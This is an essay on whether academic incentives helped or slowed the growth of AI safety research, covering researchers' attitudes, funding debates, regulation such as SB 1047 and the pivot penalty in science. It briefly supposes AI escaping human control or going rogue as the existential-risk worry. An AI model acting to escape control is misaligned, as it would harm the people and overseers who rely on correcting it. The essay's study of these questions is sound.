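# Do academic incentives help or hinder new AI safety fields?

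## The two arguments and what each predicts

AI safety research studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it. It is one example of a safety field, a research area devoted to preventing harm from a technology. For years most academics treated it as "very fringe", as David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, put it in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. By the mid-2020s it was a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra told the same outlet, adding that academia was "not hurting for students".

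Academic incentives could explain either half of that history. According to the *devaluation argument*, established researchers resist a safety field because it would make their existing work less valuable. According to the *reward argument*, ambitious researchers should welcome a new concern because those who take it up get credit, money and jobs. The reward argument fits how quickly departments eventually took up the subject, but if it is right, machine-learning researchers neglected the subject for a surprisingly long time. The devaluation argument could explain that neglect, though it makes the quick uptake surprising.

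### The field and the credit system

The modern field grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, popularised its best-known thought experiment, a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, founded a research centre on the problem at Berkeley. Much of the work is on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act in line with human values. Other researchers study what happens inside neural networks or test models for dangerous abilities. The debate about incentives has mostly been about the most extreme worry, existential risk, which is the possibility that AI could escape human control and wipe out humanity.

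University researchers work for salary and for academic credit, which is recognition in the form of publications, citations, prizes, posts and standing among peers. Credit builds up around a research agenda, the connected questions, methods and skills on which a researcher or group has based its work and reputation. A doctoral student typically takes over part of a supervisor's agenda, publishes within it, wins a post through those papers and then recruits students to continue it. After twenty years, the agenda is most of what a professor can show a grant panel. Leaving it brings a measured "pivot penalty", meaning that work tends to have less impact the further it is from the author's earlier work.

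Gatekeepers are the reviewers, editors, grant panels and hiring committees who decide which work is fit to publish, fund or hire for. Most are established researchers with their own agendas. Reviewers have less control in machine learning than in other fields because researchers post papers online before review. Adam Gleave of the safety organisation FAR.AI told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time of a conference. Researchers cannot bypass hiring committees as easily.

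### The devaluation argument

The argument needs three premises:

1. Attention to the risks of advanced AI lowers the value of existing research agendas.
2. The researchers who hold those agendas notice the threat, whether or not they admit it to themselves.
3. The threat changes what they say, fund and publish.

Yampolskiy (2021) states this argument most plainly, in *AI Risk Skepticism*. Yampolskiy argues that people whose career, funding, prestige and stock options depend on the unobstructed development of AI find it very difficult to accept that what they are building may be unsafe. Yampolskiy says they fear that conceding this would lead to extra safety work on every project, then a loss of competitiveness, a moratorium like the one on human cloning, and perhaps an outright ban. This fear could explain how the first premise works, but it fits companies better than universities. Yampolskiy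 draws historical parallels with tobacco and oil firms, and groups academics with chief executives. A professor of computer vision in 2015 usually had no stock options and no product to defend in court, so the loss would have to be of grants, students or standing. Yampolskiy also lists conflict of interest last among six sources of scepticism, after others such as not knowing the literature and having expertise in AI but not in its safety.

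There is some evidence that researchers notice the threat. Yampolskiy reports that a paper on deliberately malevolent AI prompted some senior researchers to contact its authors out of worry about its effect on funding for AI research. This is one anecdote about unnamed researchers, but it is a direct example of the second premise.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, on which current AI is built), has described feeling a related pressure himself. In an August 2023 post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that accepting the case for catastrophic risk means "questioning our own role, the value of our work". He had read Russell's 2019 book before it came out and followed its argument intellectually, but carried on with his research, "somehow looking the other way". In TIME's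 *Yoshua Bengio*, he compared the realisation to learning that you have been building a bomb. By his own account, he stood to lose the belief that his work did good; he does not mention grants or citations. His testimony therefore supports a devaluation argument about conscience, and supports one about academic credit only by extension.

Russell had watched colleagues answer warnings for years, so his writing is the natural place to look for an early version of the third premise. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Russell sorts the replies of technical audiences into denial, deflection and the instant fix. One form of deflection is to say that it would be best not to mention the risks at all. But the motive he names is group loyalty, which differs from career interest because people with nothing to lose can feel it too. A report from AI100, a long-running study of AI's future, had declared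 superhuman robots probably not even possible. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article of October 2019, Russell attributed this to "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against perceived attacks.

Russell also found it strange to defend a field by saying that it will never reach its goal. This is also a problem for the devaluation argument, because someone protecting the value of an AI agenda has little reason to talk down its prospects. A defender of the argument could answer that most agendas of the 2010s aimed at narrow tasks, and that the field had lost its funding before because of grand promises about thinking machines.

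In *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir in instalments, Krueger (2026) makes the sharpest claim about named people. Krueger recalls that Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, the three best-known figures in deep learning, all played down the risk when reporters asked about it in the mid-2010s. Krueger's explanation is that their approach had just begun to win after years as the underdog, and wondering whether that was bad would have "rained on their parade". Krueger was Bengio's student and saw some of this at close range, but the explanation is still a guess, made a decade later, about what other people were thinking.

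The second premise is ambiguous in a way that matters for any test. Researchers may recognize the threat to their work and keep quiet about risks they privately believe in, or the threat may bias their beliefs about the risks. Anonymous surveys should show more worry than public statements if researchers are keeping quiet, and about the same amount if their beliefs are biased.

### The reward argument

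According to the reward argument, the same institutions help new safety fields. On this view, universities give credit for work that is new and important, and a young safety field has many unsolved problems and few competitors, so a decent early paper can become the one everybody later cites. A further assumption is that researchers see this opportunity and that gatekeepers let them pursue it, because departments want students and funders want people to fund.

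People tend to make this argument in passing. Saphra and a co-author, Sarah Wiegreffe, did so in a 2024 paper on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a neural network computes. They wrote that demand for advisors had pushed some natural language processing researchers towards the field, and joked about its appeal in a passage that Transformer quotes: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The joke describes how demand from students and funders draws researchers into a field. Researchers move most easily when a new field needs skills they already have. These researchers already studied language models, and the new demand made their skills more valuable. Some could join by relabelling, that is, by describing existing work in the new field's terms without changing it much.

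Robert Trager was a political scientist at UCLA with what he calls a totally different research agenda when his friend Allan Dafoe switched to AI, after the program AlphaGo impressed them both in 2016. Trager thought the subject was important but supposed that others were better placed to work on it. He said on the panel *Current Issues in AI Safety* (2024) that he changed his mind in 2019 after visiting Oxford, where he enjoyed the company and disagreed with much of what people told him about politics. He had seen room to contribute, which is a condition of the reward argument. He also had no machine-learning agenda to protect, so his case does not count against the devaluation argument.

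The reward argument has difficulty explaining the years when alignment was open to newcomers and few entered. Krueger writes in *Diary of a Doomer* that alignment offered the kind of novel, foundational problems scientists usually love, which were otherwise scarce in AI, and that it always surprised him how few AI researchers came out of curiosity. The reward argument can account for this because credit depends on other people recognising the work, and a pioneer in a fringe subject has few qualified reviewers, few posts to apply for and few colleagues to cite the result. The incentive would then be weak or negative until a field passes some threshold of respectability, and strong afterwards. But this version of the argument would only explain how a field grows, leaving its start unexplained.

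### Explanations that need no self-interest

Before he wrote about parades, Krueger had explained the dismissal differently. In *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 comment piece for *New Scientist*, he argued that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". In his account, several cycles of hype had come to nothing by 2012, and most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They had narrowed their ambitions to tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers assumed they were ignorant and dismissed the worry as science fiction, often without knowing the arguments.

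His own experience on entering the field supports this account. Krueger writes in *Diary of a Doomer* that when he joined the Montreal deep-learning group in 2013, he expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not really thought about it. Most had not really thought about it. People cannot defend their work against a threat they have never considered, so this account explains the early 2010s better than the devaluation argument does. It fits less well after 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* put the question in the newspapers and Krueger met open mockery. Even then, some of the dismissal was snobbery between schools of AI research. Deep-learning researchers regarded even Russell, a textbook author, as merely a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI".

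The economist Robin Hanson thought it could be too early to build a field around a problem, even a real one. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he argued that those who wait know more and have more resources to spend. His example of starting too early was people in the year 1000 setting up a field to study nuclear war. He thought a field is worth building only when the time it takes to build roughly matches the time until somebody needs it, and he put human-level AI at least a century away. Bengio had also thought in terms of decades to centuries, but in 2023 he shortened his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. Anyone who accepts both Hanson's rule and Bengio's later estimate should want a safety field at once.

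Academics may also have heard the arguments and found them poor. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in a survey on AI's future. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* of "baseless speculation about human extinction" that specified no mechanism.

Gleave's case is more telling, because he was working on safety at the time. In August 2019, as a doctoral student at Russell's Berkeley centre, he explained why he was more optimistic than many in the safety community, and the summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* gives his reasons these weights:

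- 40%: the traditional arguments for risk are unconvincing, being long chains of reasoning with little empirical support.
- 20%: the AI research community will solve the safety problem unprompted.
- 20%: AI researchers will take more interest as the problems get nearer.
- 10%: the hardest version of the problem, which he associated with MIRI, is not very compelling.
- 10%: better machine learning will make today's hard safety problems easier.

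These are one person's reasons for hope, with rough figures he gave in conversation. They don't explain why academics stayed away, but they do show that someone whose career might incline him towards alarm could find much of the case for it weak. Gleave still put the chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm without a dedicated safety effort at 60 to 70%. He also said that safety work seemed "very premature" to many researchers, and he doubted that the field would make reliability a priority before strong external or commercial pressure arrived.

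Researchers may also have resisted AI safety work less than either incentive argument assumes. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) relays a review by the blogger Scott Alexander of prominent researchers' statements. In Alexander's review, sceptics and believers both opposed panic and bans, and both thought a few bright people should start on the problem. Krakovna had reason to welcome this agreement, because she had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which was trying to bring the two camps together. A professor could also support this work being done elsewhere without wanting it in their own department.

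### What has happened since

Commercial pressure arrived with large language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had abilities that took specialised skill to draw out, so getting a model to do what it was capable of became commercially valuable. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, the field went from dismissing alignment to regarding it as a core technical problem within a few years, with a phase in between when students wanted to work on it and their professors called it a waste of time. From 2021, some professors at least as senior as Krueger began telling him that they feared extinction. Transformer reported that applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, have since risen about twentyfold in three years.

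Most newcomers joined a narrower field than the pioneers had in mind. Krueger describes the default attitude as accepting the alignment problem but denying that it threatens humanity's existence, and remembers a lingering taboo on saying otherwise. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. The devaluation theory predicts this pattern, in which researchers take up the part of a safety field that makes their models more useful and leave the part that questions whether to build them. The same pattern would appear if they simply found the evidence for the first part more convincing.

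The timing does little to separate the two arguments, because language models changed the evidence, the commercial value and the available credit at the same time. The split between students and professors is more informative, because both saw the same models but had invested different amounts in older work. Yet Krueger had seen "the exact same thing" in the early days of deep learning, which threatened older methods but carried no warning about danger. Professors may therefore resist anything that displaces their research agendas, whether or not it concerns risk. Better tests would compare people who have the same evidence but different amounts to lose, or look at times when financial incentives changed without new evidence.

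| Explanation | Who resists | Who joins | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devaluation argument | Established researchers whose agendas the field would displace or restrict, and gatekeepers from the same areas | Students, outsiders, and researchers whose agendas it leaves alone | Late, or once the field drops the claims that threaten existing work |
| Reward argument | Few people, mainly while the subject offers no posts or grants | Ambitious early-career researchers, then established ones who can transfer skills or relabel | Soon after money and recognition arrive, and then quickly |
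| Culture and history | Researchers who remember failed hype, whatever their own stake | Newcomers without that memory | When AI's successes make the old question respectable again |
| Too early, or weak arguments | Anyone who doubts the evidence, senior or junior | Anyone whom new evidence persuades, including those with most to lose | When the evidence or the expected date of advanced AI changes, whatever the funding |

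## How a safety field can lower the value of existing research

Attention to AI risk can reduce the value of a research agenda in four ways. Funders and students may move to other work. Reviewers may change what they count as good work. Governments may restrict what researchers train, release or publish. And colleagues may come to think the work is wrong, which is close to the doubt Bengio described. These losses would affect different people, and some of the clearest examples have little to do with safety.

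### Money and attention move elsewhere

If a grant panel with a fixed budget decides that preventing an AI catastrophe is urgent, it sets money aside for that work, and applicants on other subjects compete for the rest. Those who lose out can pay fewer doctoral students, so they publish less, and after some years their subject looks less promising to the next panel. This doesn't happen if the money is new, such as a gift from a donor who would otherwise have given nothing to computer science.

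The complaint has come mainly on behalf of research on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Three Montreal academics and a Google vice president (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) replied in the magazine Noema that governments pass only so many laws, that academics "have limited bandwidth", and that funding has to follow priorities. They compared the risk to a large asteroid impact, which has happened before but is unlikely, so defence against it gets little money. They thought extinction by a rogue AI was unlikely too, because AI depends on people for power, chips and repairs, and there would be warning at each step towards an economy that could run without people. They did not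 want research on the risk to stop, but they objected to ranking it above work on labour, cybersecurity, privacy and biased decisions.

Van Erven, the Amsterdam researcher who regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey, told Scientific American that vague talk of extinction was a "smokescreen" that drew attention away from more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that the organisers had recruited from the top AI venues and left out the two main conferences on AI and ethics. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, did not share the critics' view that the concerns compete for a fixed amount of attention. She replied that they "all add together" as a reason to be careful.

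Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts the public from present harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the US and UK saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described the harm it does now, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which already concerned them more. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes describing the existential threat as "sci-fi doom" and points out that any bias she had would have favored the opposite result.

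The result is good evidence that discussing long-term risks doesn't distract newspaper readers from present ones, but it is much weaker evidence about grants, because a person can be very worried about both at once but a panel can't spend the same money on both. Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Finding out whether safety research has taken money from fairness research would require following budgets over several years.

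If funders follow public opinion, though, researchers who study present harms are in the stronger position. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about lost jobs and damage to mental health raised more concern than those about extinction. The authors work for campaign and policy groups that want the public to mobilise over AI, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work.

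### The standard of good work changes

Machine learning researchers need an agreed way to show that one system is better than another. They usually use a benchmark, a standard test on which anyone can compare scores. People who study safety ask other questions, such as how badly a system fails on rare inputs, or whether a high score reflects the ability the test was supposed to measure. If reviewers start asking these questions too, a two-point gain on a benchmark is no longer enough for a paper, and a group that specialises in such gains has to learn something else or publish less.

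Natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, has gone through a larger change in standards than this, for reasons unrelated to safety. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers about the field's history. The oldest remembered a small community that judged systems by watching demonstrations, and "patient money" from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which didn't require particular results. Benchmarks spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as statistical methods displaced hand-written rules. One interviewee recalled that after Anthony Tether took over DARPA in 2001, the agency wanted to see metrics every year.

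Some interviewees regretted the change because funders stopped supporting ideas that did not score well immediately, including neural networks, which stayed out of favour until 2011. Others thought measurement had helped the field drop methods that were popular for their elegance but worked badly. Either way, a new standard can hold back a research agenda for a decade, even one that later succeeds.

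In the interviews, held between November 2022 and May 2023, participants felt that benchmark gains were the only results reviewers accepted without further justification. One described the immediate goal of a typical paper as getting "another 2%". Yet many participants gave "pushing numbers" low status and thought it suited graduate students. A mid-career researcher was happy to leave it to them and "do interesting stuff". A safety field that made benchmark gains count for less would therefore hurt students most, because they need the papers, but the devaluation argument is about resistance from professors.

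Safety researchers may not need to change anyone's standards either. The interviewees described a cycle in which researchers rush to find easy applications of a new method, and when these run out, work on the method's flaws becomes more prominent. That work includes studies of bias and of how models work internally. Once the easy gains are gone, someone who wants to study a method's dangers can therefore find a receptive audience without first persuading the field that gains don't matter.

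### Rules restrict what researchers may train, release or publish

Laws on advanced AI usually apply to models above a threshold, such as the amount of computing used in training. Developers of those models have to test, report or wait. Universities rarely train models that large, so the laws mainly threaten them indirectly. If a law makes developers cautious about releasing models, academics who study those models have less to work with.

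California's SB 1047 divided academics over this danger. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them for breaking the rules.

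Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet image collection helped start the deep-learning boom, opposed the bill in Fortune that August. She argued that developers would stop sharing their models openly if they could be held responsible for other people's misuse, and that this would hurt universities, which depend on open models. Andrew Ng, who teaches at Stanford and invests in AI companies, argued that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI rather than the general technology. LeCun, then both a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta, also opposed the bill, largely to defend open models.

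Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill in a joint letter, calling it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They thought the risks were severe, and noted that the bill required no licence and let companies assess their own models. The bill also provided for a public computing cluster, which could have helped universities that cannot afford to train large models.

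Career interest is a poor predictor of who took which side. Bengio, Hinton and Russell had devoted as much of their careers to AI as Li and LeCun had, and all five were too eminent to lose their posts over a bill. Commercial interest is a somewhat better one, since LeCun worked for Meta, Ng was an investor and Li was starting a company. But Li's point about open models would also apply to an academic with no commercial interest.

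The most recent large proposal comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for US legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, or begin using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test these models, and the government could block their training or release.
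3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A waiting period would delay the use of a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Regulators would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Almost none of this would apply directly to a university. The framework covers only companies at or near the frontier, according to a summary in *AI* by the technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026). The framework could even help some academics. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton (2026) that there needs to be AI expertise "that is not owned by AI companies".

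A lot depends on how a law defines the frontier. An earlier draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complained that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Some people concerned with safety thought the draft was too lax, including Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

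Few university groups could get enough chip time for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. A single Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so the run would take about 7 million chip-hours, or more than nine months on 1,000 chips. But chips improve, and a threshold fixed at that level would eventually cover a well-funded academic consortium. State laws might cover one sooner. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states "should be free to go further in most areas".

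Access is the more immediate problem, as it was for Li. A government that can block a release can also keep a model from outside researchers, and Anthropic has already paused general release of its new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Its own policy also bars staff from using a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training, though they may use it for safety and security work during that time. Amodei wants the legal wait to be 60 to 90 days. Under such a rule, two equally skilled researchers would get the newest model at different times if their work had different purposes. So far this affects people inside companies, since most academics get a model only when the public does.

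Richards and colleagues also objected to rules that would affect academics more directly, such as limits on the open release of models and datasets, and to the idea of making researchers fill in questionnaires about how their work might add to existential risk. They feared that the forms would distract people from checking whether results are reproducible or whether models amplify social bias. They also argued that most AI researchers do not want their field regulated like nuclear weapons research, and took this as a sign that those researchers regard extinction as a distant prospect. That inference is weak, since people may reject a belief because they dislike what would follow from it, as they do according to the devaluation argument.

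A moratorium on research would be far worse for universities than any of these rules. Some people want to pause AI development, though Amodei calls this "both infeasible and undesirable". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks slowing down is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. A researcher who fears a halt is therefore responding to something people are asking for, even if the bills now under discussion would not impose it.

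### The work acquires a stigma

Moral criticism can lower the value of research even when budgets and laws stay the same. Students hesitate to join a group whose work their friends condemn, colleagues argue about the work in public, and the researcher may begin to doubt it too.

The NLP community had a dispute of this kind over language models. Timnit Gebru, then an AI ethics researcher at Google, asked the linguist Emily Bender whether she knew of papers on the downsides of ever larger models. They and their colleagues then wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". The reaction was something like a civil war, according to Quanta Magazine's oral history (2025), which drew on interviews with 19 current and former NLP researchers. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India agreed with some of the paper's points but disliked how the whole community "organized themselves for and against" it,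 and she left Twitter because of the stress. Julie Kallini, then an undergraduate at Princeton, saw people she admired on different sides and did not know which to join.

Another stigma concerned dependence on the companies that controlled the models and had nothing to do with danger. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, recalled that for a while it was "really frowned upon" to publish studies mainly about GPT-3, because the model was a private product that researchers had to pay to use.

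Both stigmas weakened as the models succeeded. The doctoral student Liam Dugan remembered that the halls of the main NLP conference in December 2023 were full of work on prompting and evaluating language models. By then, critics could face hostility too. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, showed in late 2023 that the latest GPT models were bad at multiplying numbers with three or four digits. People who did no experiments themselves asked whether she had done hers correctly, and she said it felt "almost as if I'd hurt their baby". She worried about becoming known only as a naysayer and has since turned to other problems. Moral disapproval can make research unpleasant, but in NLP it did not stop people from taking up the work that critics condemned.

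### What language models did to older research

NLP researchers lost agendas in these years for a simpler reason: the models could do the tasks. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that broke records on many tests at once. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, remembered that "so many projects were dropped on the floor". GPT-3 followed in June 2020. Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had what he calls a "career-existential crisis" when he tried it on his recent students' dissertation topics and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month.

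ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said a lot of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. At a natural language processing conference the following week, people asked each other whether it would be the field's last. R. Thomas McCoy of Yale pointed out that researchers often lose a single project to a rival, but ChatGPT eliminated whole types of research. Christopher Potts of Stanford, who used to work on classifying sentences as positive or negative in feeling, says questions the field once thought central have become peripheral.

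Seniority gave some protection. "It helps to have tenure when something like this happens," Callison-Burch said. Some doctoral students formed support groups, and Dugan remembered that those already writing dissertations "had to pivot hard". Nobody he knew quit, though some put in less effort.

Nineteen interviews cannot show how many agendas collapsed, and some interviewees doubt that theirs did. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen is not worried, because she does not think anyone has solved language. Earlier upheavals had similar effects, however. One participant told Gururaja et al. that colleagues from linguistics departments had left NLP because its focus on machine learning alienated them. Even as individual agendas lost value, NLP became far more important and kept growing, from 715 people publishing in its main venues in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022.

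None of the researchers in Quanta Magazine's history blames safety research for these losses, but the losses leave less value for a safety field to remove. Suppose an agenda is worth *V* to its owner in future papers, grants and students, and a safety field would remove a fraction *d* of that value. The owner would lose *d* × *V*. If language models have already cut *V* by 70%, this loss is also 70% smaller, so the owner has less reason to resist the new field and gives up less by joining it.

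Michael's career fits this reasoning. He watched benchmark research turn into a contest of scale, which did not interest him, thought that NLP would become irrelevant unless it adapted, and now works on alignment. Bowman's career fits it less well. He checked the results submitted to a leading benchmark and noticed that the gains increasingly came from scaling up old or simple ideas. He concluded that powerful general systems were coming and that the stakes would rise. This was before GPT-3 came out, so he seems to have responded to evidence about AI rather than to the loss of an agenda. He now works at Anthropic.

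Researchers who rebuilt their careers around language models have a new agenda to protect, and that agenda depends on the systems that safety laws cover. Some also have money at stake. Tal Linzen, who works at New York University and Google, finds it confusing to pretend that a conversation is scientific when some participants have a stake in a company potentially worth $50 billion. The devaluation argument should therefore have been weakest in NLP just after the models made the old topics obsolete, and should become stronger as researchers put more work into the new ones.

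### Which agendas are most exposed

Some kinds of research have much more to lose than others. The ratings here are judgements based on the cases above, not measurements.

| Agenda | What a safety field could take from it | Exposure to a safety field | Exposure to AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: making AI systems able to do more | Freedom to train and release large models, moral standing, credit for benchmark gains | High at the frontier, moderate elsewhere | High wherever a larger model can do the task |
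| Fairness: finding and reducing discrimination by AI | Grants and public attention | Moderate | Low, since new models bring new cases |
| Theory: mathematical study of how and when learning works | Some grants and students | Low | High where models can find the proofs |
| Robustness: making systems reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | Very little | Low, with a good chance of gain | Moderate, since defences for old models go out of date |
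| Older AI methods, such as hand-written rules | Very little that they have not already lost | Low | High, and mostly in the past |

Companies do most of the frontier work that laws would restrict. A threshold of 10²⁵ training operations poses little threat to a university group that improves small models. The greater threat is that a company's next model will make the group's results obsolete. Robustness researchers are best placed, because safety funders want the skills they already have and some can join the field by relabelling their work. Fairness researchers gain if lawmakers decide to regulate AI's present harms, but they may have to compete for grants with people who worry about extinction. Their objections to the extinction debate therefore fit the devaluation argument, but people who study harm that is already happening would probably object anyway.

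On this reasoning, people who work on older methods should be the most willing to hear warnings about deep learning. Russell, whom deep-learning researchers dismissed as old-fashioned, was early to give such warnings. But people who doubt the new methods may also doubt that those methods could ever be dangerous. Raymond Mooney, director of the AI laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, still thinks the transformer, the network design behind BERT and GPT, is conceptually the wrong model for language, although he admits that it did amazing things with enough data. Bender calls the shift towards chatbots "a dead end". Someone who believes that has little reason to fear that a chatbot's successors will take over the world, even if her own research would lose little value when other people feared it.

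## What it costs to change research direction

A professor whose research agenda is losing value can move to a new subject, but would have to learn its literature, methods and audience almost from scratch. This could be a simpler explanation for why few established academics took up AI safety, since they may have had nothing against it and still found the move too much work. It would explain why they didn't write safety papers themselves but, unlike the devaluation argument, not why they would dismiss other people's.

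The best measurement of the pivot penalty comes from *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which compared millions of papers across science with their authors' earlier work.

### How far a paper moves

Hill and colleagues use journals as a stand-in for subjects. For each paper they count how often its references point to each journal, and they do the same for everything the author published in the previous three years. They then take the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when both contain the same journals in the same proportions and 0 when they have no journal in common. The size of the pivot is one minus that similarity:

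pivot = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** is the new paper's list and **b** is the earlier one. For a paper with several authors, they average the authors' pivots.

Suppose a computer vision researcher has recently cited a vision journal 8 times, a machine-learning journal 6 times and a policy journal 0 times, which gives the list (8, 6, 0). The researcher then writes a paper on how governments should test AI, with the list (0, 6, 8). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 36. Each list has length √(64 + 36) = 10, so the similarity is 36/(10 × 10) = 0.36 and the pivot is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. A paper on why vision systems fail on odd images might instead have the list (6, 8, 0). The sum would then be 96 and the pivot only 0.04.

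Hill and colleagues give examples from 2020 papers on COVID-19. A virologist who had studied the related MERS virus in camels had a pivot of 0.18. A vaccine researcher who had worked on HIV and influenza had a pivot of 0.51. A researcher who had modelled urban crime and turned to forecasting the epidemic had a pivot of 0.95.

The measure works less well in computing. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and databases treat each year's proceedings as a separate journal, so someone who cites the same conference every year can appear to have changed subject. In three small computing fields, papers with larger pivots do slightly better, while the larger fields show the usual penalty. The figures are only a rough guide to machine learning.

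### The size of the penalty

Hill and colleagues sorted 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 by pivot size, or how far each paper moved from its author's earlier work. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Papers with the smallest pivots received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, and those with the largest received 55% fewer. Impact falls as pivot size grows in 93.5% of the 153 fields they examined, and in most fields the decline has become steeper over time.

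These figures leave out work that never reaches a journal. Hill and colleagues also followed 1.07 million preprints (papers posted online before formal publication) from 2015 to 2018. Nearly all the preprints with the smallest pivots were formally published within five years, but the rate was about 35% lower for those with the largest pivots. The lower publication rate probably matters less in machine learning, where people read and cite preprints anyway.

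The evidence doesn't show that older researchers face a much larger penalty for changing direction, even though they have more to leave behind. In papers from 2010, each further year of an author's career made the penalty about 1.6% steeper, which Hill and colleagues call small, though it adds up to about a third over twenty years. When they compared each author's papers only with that author's other papers, the penalty was smaller for senior researchers. Across the full range of pivot sizes, the chance of a hit fell by 5.0 percentage points for people in their first three years and by 3.1 points for those with ten or more years behind them, a difference that could easily be chance. Krueger's professors, who called alignment a waste of time while their students wanted to work on it, probably had some reason other than a larger penalty for senior researchers.

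### Who pivots, and what citations miss

The raw comparison could mislead if weaker researchers move more often, and there is some sign that they do early in their careers. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive tenth of scientists switch less than average in their first twelve years and more than average later. Early switchers may be leaving subjects that were not going well.

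Hill and colleagues answer this objection by comparing papers by the same person. An author's smallest pivots have about a 7.1% chance of becoming hits, and the largest about 3.2%. In their regressions, this comparison makes the pivot penalty between a third and nearly a half smaller than in the raw data. A good part of the raw gap therefore reflects which researchers pivot, but the rest still needs explaining. People may also pivot at bad moments, such as after running out of ideas, and comparing authors with themselves doesn't rule that out.

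Some of the rest could come from reputation, since readers in a new field do not know the newcomer's name. To test this, Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same author had published in the same journal, where the audience should be much the same. The penalty shrank by only about a quarter, so most of it seems to have another cause. The obvious explanation is that people know less about a subject they have just entered. This fits evidence from biomedicine. According to *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, a researcher's papers get about 25% more citations when that researcher's specialisation rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between researchers. The gain is smaller for people with longer careers.

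Another objection is that citations are a poor measure of what research is worth. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) summarises a public review of an earlier draft, organised by The Unjournal. The reviewer thought the draft neglected the benefits of pivoting, and that the rewards might come later or depend on journals' changing preferences. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields. The published version addresses timing and fields by showing that the penalty is similar after two, five and ten years, and that it remains when 154 broad fields replace the 40,225 journals.

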